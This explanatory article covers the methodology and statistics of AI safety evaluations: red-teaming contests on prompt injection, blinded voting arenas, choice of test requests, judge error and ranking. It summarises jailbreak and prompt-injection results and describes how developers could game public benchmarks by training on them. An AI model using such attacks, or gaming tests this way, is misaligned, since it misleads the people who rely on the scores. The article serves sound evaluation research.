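AI developers were closely involved in both contests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor the 2025 contest, though the UK AI Security Institute was the main sponsor, helped calibrate the automatic judging and decided all the appeals. For the contest published in 2026, Dziemian and colleagues state that Anthropic proposed it and made suggestions about the design and the paper. Meta helped develop the scenarios, and OpenAI commented on the paper. The paper's authors include staff from all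 three companies but none from Google.

There is little sign of favouritism in the results, even though the company that proposed the contest came first and a company with no authors on the paper came last. Amazon and Meta also worked on the scenarios, but their models were among the more vulnerable. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave feedback on the scoring and the scenarios.

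A company will naturally propose a contest about a danger it has already worked on. Anthropic, for example, might have trained its models against hidden instructions earlier than other companies did. The ranking would then be accurate for prompt injection, but a contest about another kind of harm might have ranked the models differently. An outside body could reduce this bias by choosing the subject itself.

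In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI, which contributed to the method of analysis, thinks that such rankings can help users understand the risks of the models they might adopt. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as a measure of security in real use. Both positions make sense. The contest is useful for telling very weak models from very strong ones, but a buyer should not expect one attack in 200 to succeed on Opus in real use.

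### Later rounds

Gray Swan relaunched its contest site on 20 October 2026 with a new competition on hidden instructions, offering $300,000 in prizes. Kahn reported that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI provided the money. Gray Swan also helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release, so it compares companies that are also its clients.

A newer round called Hazard Hunt ran from 16 to 27 November. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that, of 24 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. We cannot tell from these rates whether models have improved since the earlier contests, because the models, tasks and attackers all changed.

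Future contests may depend even more on a few people. Fredrikson told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The best attacker on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, partly to bring in new people.

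### When participants recognise a model

Participants can get around an alias by asking the chatbot who made it, since some will answer truthfully. The organiser can delete company names from the answers before showing them, or instruct the model not to reveal them, though an added instruction changes the configuration under test. The GSMA's rules instead penalise participants, who are immediately disqualified and disconnected if they submit anything that tries to identify a model's owner.

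Even if that rule stops people from asking, they may still recognise a model by its habits of wording, layout and refusal. Someone who has read thousands of Claude's answers may recognise another. In 2025 Sun, Yin and colleagues reported in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* that a trained classifier could tell which of five chatbots had written an answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The differences remained even after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the text. People are presumably worse at this than a classifier, but a participant could use one.

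Recognizing a hidden model is a more direct threat to voting than to attacking. In the same year, Huang, Nasr and colleagues showed that a voter could identify the model behind an anonymous answer with more than 95% accuracy, and so could consistently vote for or against a chosen model. In their simulation of Chatbot Arena, about a thousand such votes were enough to change the ranking.

The design of a contest can also reveal models' identities. If three models disappear from the menu whenever a task involves images, participants can infer that those three cannot process images. A new alias that appears midway through the contest, soon after a well-publicised release, is even easier to identify.

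The organiser can check how well the blinding worked by asking participants at the end which system they think was which. Suppose 200 people guess which of two aliases was chatbot A, and 130 are right. Pure guessing would give about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 130 is far too many for chance. If a share *g* of the participants really knew and the rest guessed, then

*g* + (1 − *g*)/2 = 0.65,

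which gives *g* = 0.30. About 30% of the participants saw through the aliases. The organiser should publish that figure and check whether the ranking changes when it leaves out everyone who was confident and right. A changed ranking would be a warning sign, though not proof of bias, because the people who recognise models are probably also the most experienced attackers.

### Voting on safety

Visitors to the website TSArena vote on models instead of attacking them. The site sends the same risky request to two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. The visitor picks the model that handled the request better, and only then sees which models answered. The requests cover 12 subjects, including fraud, medical misinformation and self-harm.

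This design avoids several problems of a contest because both models receive identical requests, nobody can concentrate on a favourite target, and one brilliant attacker cannot change the result. Participants also need no special skill, so many more people can take part. But the requests do not adapt to the models, so the votes are weak evidence of how well either would resist a persistent attacker.

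A vote also measures which answer people prefer, not whether either answer is dangerous. One of two dangerous answers can still win, and the better-written of two safe answers probably will. Suppose chatbots A and B receive the same 100 harmful requests. A gives dangerous help on 10 of them and B on 2 others, and both refuse the remaining 88. Voters always reject a dangerous answer, but they prefer A's politer refusals 60% of the time. A then wins 0.6 × 88 + 2, or about 55 of the 100 votes, despite giving dangerous help five times as often as B.

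Real voters would not spot every dangerous answer. Most people cannot tell whether instructions for a chemical process would work, and voters may prefer a confident refusal to a more careful answer. TSArena acknowledges the second risk. It started with no panel of expert reviewers and only 500 comparisons, or about 42 for each of its 12 subjects if spread evenly. Even if all 42 were between the same two models, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way.

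Votes are more useful for questions where public opinion is the evidence. If someone asks about a medicine and could be either worried or suicidal, visitors can reasonably judge which answer was kinder and which was needlessly unhelpful. They can also say whether a refusal of a harmless request was insulting, which attack contests rarely measure. The organiser of the fraud test could ask ordinary bank customers to compare pairs of refusals, and let the fraud investigators decide whether an answer was dangerous.

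## Choosing the test requests and marking the answers

In the fraud test, 60 participants will attack both chatbots with the same 300 goals, and two fraud investigators will mark the 3,000 conversations. The scores will be wrong if some goals are harmless, or if the investigators misread one chatbot's answers more often than the other's. More conversations would not correct either problem.

### From police records to 300 goals

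The threat model describes a fraudster with no technical training, so the goals should be frauds that such a person commits. The organiser puts last year's police records in random order, takes them one at a time and rewrites each as a goal, such as getting a small business to pay a false invoice. Some records will be useless because the fraud needed no writing or advice, as when a thief used a stolen card. The organiser should drop those under a rule written beforehand and move on to the next record, because staff who pick replacements by hand will tend to choose the frauds they find interesting.

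A random draw also sets the mix of subjects, which can greatly affect the scores. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found mean safety scores ranging from 95.7% in one category of harm to 24.3% in another. An organiser could raise or lower every system's average by changing how many requests come from each category. If A is weak on investment fraud and B on fake charities, the mix also determines which scores higher. Police records don't give a perfect mix, because many victims never report a fraud, but they are better than a list that staff made up.

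The people who write the requests can also introduce bias. Someone who tries out requests on one model will tend to keep those that worked, and the finished list will then test for that model's weaknesses but not its rivals'. Scale Labs tried to prevent this in one of its adversarial test sets. Its red teamers wrote 91.5% of the requests from scratch without aiming at any particular model. A member of the safety team who had written none of the requests and had seen no model's responses then chose which to keep.

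### Requests that are not really harmful

Only one of the ten political requests that Chouldechova and colleagues checked clearly violated OpenAI's policy. Most of the seven borderline requests began with "Can you", so a model could truthfully say yes without doing the task. One request asked about campaign materials for different demographic groups but never mentioned politics, and Llama 3 took it as a question about marketing. Another asked for help making a chatbot for political advocacy, and Llama 3 gave instructions with too little detail for a beginner to use.

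Llama 3 refused the one request that clearly broke the policy and answered the others. A judge that counted every answer as a failure would have penalized it for those replies, which arguably broke no rule.

Even without a jailbreak, models "failed" on 31% to 52% of the full set of 160 requests, and on 80% to 94% in categories such as adult content. These scores should have been a warning that some requests were poorly chosen. One adult content request, for example, asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. When ordinary chatbots answer most requests in a category without a jailbreak, the organiser should reread the requests before concluding that the chatbots are dangerous.

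The audit covered only one category in detail, and it relied on the researchers' reading of a policy that OpenAI has changed several times since. Another reader might classify a few of the seven borderline requests differently. Even so, a list in which one request in ten clearly violates the policy cannot support a claim about how often models break it.

Harmless requests on the harmful list can also favour the wrong system. Suppose 30 of the 300 goals are really harmless, and both chatbots fail on 2% of the other 270, or 5.4 goals on average. Chatbot A declines half of the harmless goals and chatbot B helps with all of them. The measured failure rates are then

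A: (5.4 + 15) / 300 = 6.8%

B: (5.4 + 30) / 300 = 11.8%

B looks much more dangerous because it recognised 15 more harmless requests.

Two fraud investigators should check every goal before anyone sends it to a chatbot. Each should separately write down what a complete answer would contain and what a fraudster could do with it. The organiser should keep the goal only if both investigators would count that answer as a failure by the chatbot, and should publish the number of goals rejected. Each goal should also request the material itself, such as the text of a letter, because a chatbot asked only whether it could write the letter can say yes without doing any harm.

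### Public or secret requests

Chouldechova and colleagues could audit the 160 requests only because the other team had published them. Outsiders cannot find the same fault in a secret list. But a developer can train a model on a published list, either deliberately or by including it in data collected from the web. An organiser who reruns the test on the developer's next version may then think the model has become safer when it has only learned the test requests.

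Several organisers now keep at least some of their test material private. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. Scale AI uses both public and private requests for its leaderboard on FORTRESS, a test about national security and public safety. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the private share of its Decision Index, which compares models that make decisions, from 25% to 45%, partly to make the index harder to game.

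An organiser can run an open-weight model on its own computers without the developer seeing the test requests. To test a closed model, the organiser has to send the whole list to the developer's servers, where it may remain in the logs. The next round needs new requests because the list may no longer be secret from the developers of closed models.

For the fraud test, the organiser could publish 30 of the goals before testing, enough to show readers what they are like, and the other 270 afterwards. The organiser could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full list before testing. This is a short code that would change if anyone altered a goal, so anyone could later check that the final list was the original one.

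A much larger test could use public and private requests in equal numbers, matched for difficulty. If one system did far better on the public half while its rivals did about equally well on both halves, that system's developer had probably trained it on the public requests.

### Why the test needs harmless requests

In a test with only harmful requests, a system that refuses everything would come first. Pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject, as FORTRESS does, prevents this. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency, who might ask for a summary of public reports on an accident at a chemical plant or ask how to cause one. A system that reacts only to the subject will refuse both requests, while a better one will answer the first and refuse the second.

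Harmless twins of the harmful requests make a better control than random harmless questions. Any chatbot will answer a question about cooking, so a list of such questions would show almost no over-refusal. Even harmless requests that sound dangerous can become too easy for models. Stanford AIMS Lab now marks XSTest, which includes such requests, as saturated.

Developers often have to trade harmful answers against refusals of harmless requests. Scale AI trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to resist the harmful requests in FORTRESS, and tested it before and after with 500 harmful requests and a harmless counterpart to each. With reasoning on, the first stage of training reduced the risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without increasing refusals of harmless requests. Later stages reduced the score to 15.3, but the share of harmless requests refused rose from 8.0% to 12.5%.

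This trade-off can be avoided, however. Scale AI trained a second model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, to decline requests to profile people by traits such as religion or national origin. The share it declined rose from 8% to 59%, and it still completed 99.8% of the matching lawful requests.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis's Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, measures how often 56 models refuse harmful requests and how often they answer harmless ones. It uses versions of four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) and the company's own adversarial test. The score is a weighted mean of the two rates, with refusals of harmful requests counting for more because the harms are so serious.

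The first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Its categories include offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. This avoids most of the problems with the political requests. But developers have probably worked hardest on preventing these harms, and a high score is not evidence that a model will protect private data or avoid flattering its users.

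Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models on their developers' own endpoints, so any filters there affect the result. It runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, so any filters the developer uses on its own service don't count, however good they are. This setup suits the index's stated purpose of simulating what a motivated person could do with each model, but it doesn't suit a comparison of how well developers train their models.

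A bigger weakness is that four of the five parts of the Safety Index are public, even though Artificial Analysis had increased the private share of its Decision Index only three weeks earlier. Scale AI's work on Nemotron shows how much training can change a score on one of the public parts, FORTRESS. Scale trained the model on a separate set of requests, but the red team that wrote them also worked on FORTRESS, so some of the improvement may come from the model having learned that team's style.

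Companies with an interest in the results also helped choose which harms the index covers. Artificial Analysis developed the accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and Scale and Gray Swan were among the supporters. Industry partners identified the harms that most concerned them. NVIDIA makes the Nemotron models, and Scale published its improved FORTRESS scores for one of them on the day the index appeared. These ties are a good reason to look at the individual evaluations as well as the combined score, though they don't mean the index favours NVIDIA, and few people would object to the harms chosen.

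### How the weight changes the winner

Let *R* be the percentage of harmful requests a system refuses, *H* the percentage of harmless requests it answers, and *w* the weight on refusals. A simple weighted score is

*S* = *wR* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

The table applies three weights to two invented systems, E and F, and to one that refuses everything.

| System | *R* | *H* | Score with *w* = 1/2 | Score with *w* = 2/3 | Score with *w* = 4/5 |
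|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 98% | 80% | 89.0 | 92.0 | 94.4 |
| F | 90% | 96% | 93.0 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50.0 | 66.7 | 80.0 |

F wins with equal weights, which always rank systems in the same order as Youden's J. The two systems tie when refusals have two-thirds of the weight, and E wins when refusals have more. The winner depends on the weights even though the systems stay the same, so anyone comparing two close scores on a weighted index should look at *R* and *H* separately before deciding which system is better.

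In the last row, where refusing harmful requests has a weight of four-fifths, a system that refuses everything scores 80, while one that refuses 75% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones scores 78. Such a heavy weight partly brings back the problem that the harmless requests were meant to solve, which is that a system can score well by refusing too much. The organiser can prevent this with a separate limit on over-refusal, as in the registered claim for the fraud test.

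One way to choose the weight is to estimate how much damage each error does. Suppose a share *p* of the requests are harmful, and helping with one does *c* times as much damage as refusing a harmless request. The weight that minimises total damage is

*w* = *pc* / (*pc* + 1 − *p*).

If 1% of requests are harmful, a weight of four-fifths makes *c* 396, which means the organiser counts one harmful answer as about as bad as 400 needless refusals. That number seems too low for help with a biological weapon and much too high for a rude joke, so a single weight suits a test of similar harms better than a test of very different ones.

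Taking a plain average of several tests is still a choice about how to weight them, because it treats a point on any one test as worth the same as a point on any other. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, averages six tests in its Risk Index, which CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* covers.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can miss a dangerous answer or mark a safe one as dangerous. Chouldechova and colleagues show how both errors affect the score. Let *a* be the true failure rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks as failures. Then

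expected score = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Suppose chatbots A and B both fail 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of the failures of each. It wrongly marks 1% of A's safe answers and 3% of B's, perhaps because B refuses more politely and at greater length. The expected scores are

A: 0.90 × 1% + 0.01 × 99% = 1.9%

B: 0.90 × 1% + 0.03 × 99% = 3.9%

A and B are equally safe, but B appears twice as dangerous. About three-quarters of B's recorded failures are mistakes by the judge. False alarms matter most when real failures are rare, because the judge then has more safe answers that it could mark as failures. The best models in recent contests had attack success rates of around 1% or less, so even a small rate of false alarms could change their ranking.

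The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors differ between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but it gives one a failure rate of 46% and the other 60%. Those figures mean that the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly marks 16% of its safe answers as failures. For the second system, the rates are 90% and 30%.

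In practice, judges make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. They also cite evidence that attack success rates fall as models write longer answers, possibly because the judge's errors vary with length. Other evidence they cite shows that model judges favor their own writing. In another study, a judge labeled answers harmful when they contained only a technical marker.

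Some organisers warn readers about judge error. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists mistakes by its judge model as a source of uncertainty, along with the choice of requests and variation in a system's answers to the same request. A general warning like this is useful, but it does not show whether the mistakes favoured one company.

A more detailed guide should reduce marking errors. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) has between four and seven yes-or-no questions for the judge to answer on each of its 500 harmful requests. It is easier to answer consistently whether a reply contains a particular detail than whether it is "harmful". But the guide helps only if its questions cover what an attacker would need, and a model judge can still misread a long or unusual reply.

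### Measuring judge error for each system

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system. Experts can measure it by re-marking a random sample of each system's answers, but this works badly when failures are rare. For example, 300 answers from a system that fails 1% of the time will contain only about three failures, far too few to show whether the judge catches 90% of failures or 60%.

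Rechecking everything the judge marked as a failure is more efficient. Suppose a model judge with the error rates in the example above marks all 1,500 conversations with each chatbot. It will flag about 28 of A's conversations and 58 of B's. Experts who don't know which chatbot they are reading then review all 86 and find 13 real failures for each chatbot, so the apparent gap was entirely due to false alarms.

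Missed failures take more reading to find. Even if the experts also read 300 randomly chosen unflagged conversations with each chatbot and find no failures, up to about 1% of the unflagged conversations could still be failures. That would be roughly 14 more failures for each chatbot, as many as the experts had confirmed.

The organiser can better estimate the judge's TPR for each chatbot by planting known failures. Staff take 100 safe conversations with each chatbot, edit them to include real help with a fraud, and mix them in with the rest. If the judge catches 90 of the 100 failures planted for chatbot A, its estimated TPR for A is 90%, with a standard error of three percentage points. The edited answers should keep each chatbot's usual tone and layout, since these may be what confuses the judge. The estimate will still be too high if the planted failures are more obvious than real ones.

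An organiser who knows both error rates can reverse the formula. If *m* is the measured score, then

*a* = (*m* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For B, this gives (3.87 − 3) / (90 − 3), or 1%, which is correct. But if the organiser had wrongly estimated the FPR as 4%, the formula would give a negative failure rate. The correction is useful when failures are common, but when they are rare, rereading the flagged answers is safer.

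In the fraud test, people do all the marking, and a conversation counts as a failure only if both investigators agree. Suppose each of them would catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 3% of safe answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag 81% of the real failures and only 0.09% of the safe answers. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time would then score about 0.9%. In practice, both investigators will misjudge the same difficult answers, so requiring them to agree will reduce errors by less than this. The organiser should report how often they disagreed about each chatbot, because frequent disagreement about only one chatbot would suggest that its answers are harder to judge.

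### Singapore's multilingual challenges

Marking some tests takes almost no judgement. The organiser hides a secret code, called a flag, inside each system, and an attack succeeds if the participant submits the right code. Singapore used this method in 2026, after a very different challenge in 2024.

In November and December 2024, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran a challenge with Humane Intelligence to look for stereotypes, a kind of harm on which even careful judges can disagree. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 350 participants in nine countries tested four language models in English and regional languages. The short account gives no success rates by language or model.

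The second challenge tested whether AI apps would leak protected data. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), more than 80 experts from 14 countries came to Singapore in January for a three-hour contest. They attacked seven simulated apps in English and the same seven in a language of their own country, such as Khmer, Hindi or Korean. IMDA had the apps translated by machine, and partner institutes in each country checked the translations. Each participant had different flags, so nobody could copy an answer.

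IMDA calculated success rates from the number of attempts and grouped them by four broad types of attack.

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between languages | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| How the system processes text | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Social and cultural cues | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Misleading context | 46.28% | 47.25% |

The regional versions were more vulnerable to three of the four types of attack, but one of those differences was only about one percentage point. Attacks that used social and cultural cues worked better in English. The largest difference, 31 points, was for attacks that targeted how the systems processed text.

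IMDA's comments on the English results are more favourable than its figures. It writes that the English apps "consistently prioritised internal safety guardrails" over misleading prompts, even though 46% of such attempts succeeded. It also found that identical prompts could leak data on one occasion and fail on another. In one case, a participant got an app to leak data in Khmer on the first attempt but needed 58 attempts with the same generic prompt in English, though a difference seen in a single case could owe a lot to luck.

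The contest had other limits as a comparison of languages. Participants used the same seven apps twice, so they had an advantage in whichever language came second. The regional rates are averages across countries, so a team that made few attempts can count as much as one that made many. The apps also ran on only two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and a version of Gemma that AI Singapore had adapted for the region. The results are weak evidence about leading models, for which *ROK-FORTRESS* found almost no language gap.

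IMDA did not break down the success rates by model. Even if it had, readers could not have fairly compared the two models in regional languages, because IMDA assigned one model to each country. A high rate in Vietnam, for example, could have come from the model, the Vietnamese language or the skill of the Vietnamese team. IMDA could have separated these effects by having every team attack both models in English and in its own language, in random order and with new flags each time.

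## Turning results into a ranking

After the marking, the organiser has a count of failures for each system. Suppose systems W, X, Y and Z each faced 12,000 attempts. W failed in 60 of them, or 0.5%, and the others failed in 1.0%, 1.3% and 8.5%. The systems are invented, but the rates are those of Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026. Ranking the four rates is easy, but it is harder to work out which parts of the ranking would probably hold if the contest were repeated.

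### The margin of error on 0.5%

Chance alone would change W's count in a second contest, perhaps to 52 or 71. The standard error measures the typical size of such changes. For a failure rate *p* over *n* attempts, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.005 × 0.995 / 12,000) = 0.064 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so W's interval runs from about 0.37% to 0.63%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error beside every score.

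This interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes that all 12,000 attempts are independent. In practice a skilled attacker succeeds again and again, often with the same trick. Suppose 150 participants made 80 attempts each. The within-person correlation, ρ, is 0 if one attempt tells us nothing about the same person's other attempts, and 1 if each person always succeeds or always fails. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction, called the design effect. With *m* attempts per person and an assumed ρ of 0.05, it is

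1 + (*m* − 1)ρ = 1 + 79 × 0.05 = 4.95.

Dividing the 12,000 attempts by 4.95 gives an effective sample size of about 2,400, which means they contain only as much information as 2,400 independent attempts. This widens W's interval to about 0.2–0.8%.

| System | Failures in 12,000 | Rate | Simple 95% interval | Interval allowing for clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 60 | 0.5% | 0.37–0.63% | 0.2–0.8% |
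| X | 120 | 1.0% | 0.8–1.2% | 0.6–1.4% |
| Y | 156 | 1.3% | 1.1–1.5% | 0.8–1.8% |
| Z | 1,020 | 8.5% | 8.0–9.0% | 7.4–9.6% |

The result depends heavily on ρ, which a real organiser would estimate from the data. A value of 0.01 would leave an effective sample of about 6,700, and a value of 0.2 would leave only about 710.

Uneven participation reduces the effective sample further. Suppose 15 of the 150 people made 700 attempts each and the other 135 made about 11 each. The average is still 80, but most attempts now come from those 15 people, and the effective sample falls to about 380. W's interval would then run from roughly zero to 1.2%. Dziemian and colleagues report a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for attacks on agents that use tools. Such a narrow interval suggests that they treated the attempts as independent, even though they acknowledge that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate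 influence on the results.

Attempts can also resemble each other because they share a goal or are translations of the same request. Miller found that allowing for shared questions nearly doubled the standard error on a maths test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. On a reading test with many questions per passage, allowing for the shared passages tripled it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. W's simple standard error is 55% too small, so the example is within this range.

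An organiser can avoid assuming a value for ρ by resampling whole participants. A computer draws 150 people at random from the 150, allowing repeats, and calculates the failure rate from all their attempts. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This also accounts for uneven participation, though the interval is still rough if a few people produced most of the failures.

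### Ties and multiple comparisons

To compare two systems, the organiser needs an interval or a test for the difference between them. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap, a common shortcut, misses some real differences. For example, W's and X's intervals overlap, yet a direct test gives a p-value of 0.044. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two systems were equally safe, and many researchers count anything below 0.05 as a real difference.

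That threshold is too generous for a ranking because a ranking involves many comparisons. Four systems make six pairs, and the 13 models in the contest make 78. If all 13 were equally safe, a threshold of 0.05 would still produce about four false differences on average.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, tests every pair and corrects for the number of tests, so that nobody can report only the flattering comparisons. Its corrections include Holm's method, in which the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of pairs, the second with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on. The analyst stops at the first p-value above its limit and treats that pair and all later ones as ties.

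| Pair | Gap in percentage points | p-value | Holm's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W and Z | 8.0 | below 0.0001 | 0.0083 | Z is worse |
| X and Z | 7.5 | below 0.0001 | 0.0100 | Z is worse |
| Y and Z | 7.2 | below 0.0001 | 0.0125 | Z is worse |
| W and Y | 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.0167 | Y is worse |
| W and X | 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.0250 | Tie |
| X and Y | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.0500 | Tie |

These p-values allow for clustering and assume that different people attacked each system. An analyst who ignored clustering would have found a p-value of about 0.03 for X versus Y, and would have given each of the four systems its own rank.

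W did better than Y, but X ties with both, so the systems don't divide into neat groups. The clearest way to publish this is as a range of places for each system: first or second for W, first to third for X, second or third for Y, and fourth for Z. Holm's method keeps the chance of reporting any false difference below 5%, which may be too strict for a long list. *evalci* also offers the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which instead limits the expected share of false differences among those reported.

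Two systems that tie are not necessarily equally safe. The 95% interval for the gap between X and Y runs from 0.9 points in X's favour to 0.3 points in Y's. To call them equivalent, the organiser would have to decide beforehand what size of gap is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin.

### How many attempts it takes to separate close rivals

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a gap that really exists. If X's and Y's true rates are 1.0% and 1.3%, the number of independent attempts needed on each system for 80% power is

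*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.010 × 0.990 + 0.013 × 0.987) / (0.013 − 0.010)² ≈ 19,800.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With the same clustering as before, the organiser would need about 98,000 actual attempts on each system, or more than 1,200 people making 80 each. The contest in the example has about a one-in-six chance of detecting the gap. Its organiser could have worked this out beforehand and avoided promising a strict ranking.

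Collecting more attempts from the same people adds little information. With a ρ of 0.05, 80 attempts by one person contain as much information as about 16 independent ones, and 800 contain as much as about 20. If each of the 150 participants made 800 attempts instead of 80, the effective sample would grow only from about 2,400 to about 2,900, whereas recruiting another 150 people to make 80 attempts each would double it.

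Having the same people try the same goals on both systems also helps. Miller recommends analysing the differences question by question, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. In the fraud test, the analyst can subtract A's failure rate on each of the 300 goals from B's. Suppose each chatbot's failure rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across goals, and the two chatbots' rates have a correlation of 0.5. The margin of error for the average difference is 3.2 points if the analyst treats the results as unrelated, and 2.3 points if the analyst pairs them. The analyst still has to allow for clustering, because each participant tries 25 goals.

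### When the attacker keeps trying

A failure rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an attacker can often try again. If every attempt independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

| System | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| X | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Y | 1.3% | 12% | 73% |
| Z | 8.5% | 59% | nearly 100% |

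On one attempt Z is 17 times as likely as W to fail, but over 100 attempts it is about two and a half times as likely. After 1,000 attempts both would almost certainly have failed. The choice of *K* can therefore make the same two systems look far apart or nearly level, so the organiser should base it on the threat model.

Repeating a request can succeed even without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B. They sampled 50 answers to each request and counted it as successful if the judge marked any of the 50 as harmful. By that count, 83% succeeded. The team that wrote the requests had reported 31% for the same model with one answer per request, and 88% with the team's best jailbreak.

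Those three figures aren't strictly comparable, because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge and an unusually high randomness setting. Many of the requests were also not really harmful. Nguyen and colleagues later found a similar effect at an ordinary randomness setting. They sent 50 harmful requests to a version of Llama 2. One of their judges, which scored how specific and convincing each answer was, found no successes when the model answered each request once, but a 50% success rate when it answered each request 100 times. Sampling more answers also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, so part of the increase may come from false alarms.

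The number of tries can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attack methods on one model. The first method led by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 answers per goal and the second could collect only one. When both could collect up to five, the first trailed by 50 points. The researchers also changed how the first method searched, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

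The 39% for W is doubtful because it assumes that every goal is equally hard. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that individual requests follow the formula but the average over many requests does not, because some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. Suppose systems M and N face the same 100 goals and both fail in 1% of attempts. M has a 1% chance of failing on every goal, while N fails half the time on two goals and never on the other 98. After 100 attempts at each goal, attackers will have achieved about 63 goals on M and two on N.

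Success rates on real systems are also lower than the formula predicts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that one kind of prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached almost 100% long before then.

Differences between goals always bias the formula's estimate upward, but attackers who learn from their failures can make it too low. Suspending accounts after repeated attempts also changes the figure. The organiser should therefore measure success after *K* real attempts where possible, and present any estimate from the formula as an illustration.

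### What a clean result can rule out

Sometimes a system doesn't fail at all. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 299 independent trials without a failure would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. As Kaur points out, 299 clean trials therefore exclude a failure rate of 1% or more at the 5% level. Excluding a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. Roughly, *n* clean trials exclude rates above 3/*n*.

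Clean results are much less useful for telling two low failure rates apart. A system that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 59% chance of getting through 520 trials without a failure, and one that fails 1 time in 2,000 has a 77% chance. The ratio of the first chance to the second is 0.77, where 1 would mean the result was no evidence either way. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would, after a clean result, lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 43%.

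Comparing two systems also takes far more requests than setting an upper limit on one system's failure rate. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate with 80% power would take about 4,670 requests per system, more than 15 times the 299 needed to rule out a 1% rate for one system.

All these figures depend on assumptions:

- The trials must be independent. If the requests come in groups of ten rewordings with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the organiser needs roughly 570 clean trials instead of 299.
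- The judge must catch the failures, since a judge that misses them will produce a clean result for an unsafe system.
- The test requests must resemble those that matter. A clean result on plainly worded requests puts no limit on how often a system fails when people disguise what they want.

Dziemian and colleagues' contest provides limited evidence about any single behaviour. Attackers never broke Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 of the 37 behaviours. If the 12,000 attempts against it were spread evenly, each behaviour received about 324. If those attempts were also independent, 324 failures would be just enough to rule out a 1% success rate for a single behaviour. But if attacks on a behaviour really succeeded 0.5% of the time, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that all 324 failed.

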